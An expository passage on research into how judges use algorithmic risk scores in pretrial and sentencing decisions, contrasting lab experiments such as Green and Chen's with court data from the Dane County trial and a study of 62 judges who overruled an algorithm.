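Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on judges and algorithms and concluded that scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Laboratory results vary with the setup. In one experiment they describe, people changed their predictions in 7% of cases when they saw an algorithm's advice, whereas Green and Chen's participants gave the score most of the weight. An effect's size in an experiment is therefore a poor guide to its size in court.

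Part of the reason is that experiments present information more simply than hearings do. Green and Chen's participants read a few relevant facts, always in the same form, and half of them finished all 25 predictions and the surveys within 12 minutes, which is less than 30 seconds per defendant. Bail hearings also last only two to five minutes, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), but a judge has much more to take in. A score might matter more in a hearing because it is easy to use, or less because the judge has so much other information.

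Judges can also use the extra information to correct the score, which they can't do with a short profile. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm when they overruled it. Those judges were less likely to release people when there were aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address did little to predict risk. An experiment that leaves out these details can't show whether judges overrule a score for good or bad reasons.

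Court data can at least set a limit on how widely an experimental result could apply. In the first year of the Dane County trial, the printout changed the gap in signature bonds between white and non-white defendants by about 3 points, with a margin of error of 8. If race had worked there as class did in Skeem and colleagues' experiment, with a 30-point swing across all cases, the effect would have shown up in the data. The same swing in only one case in five could easily have gone undetected in the first year.
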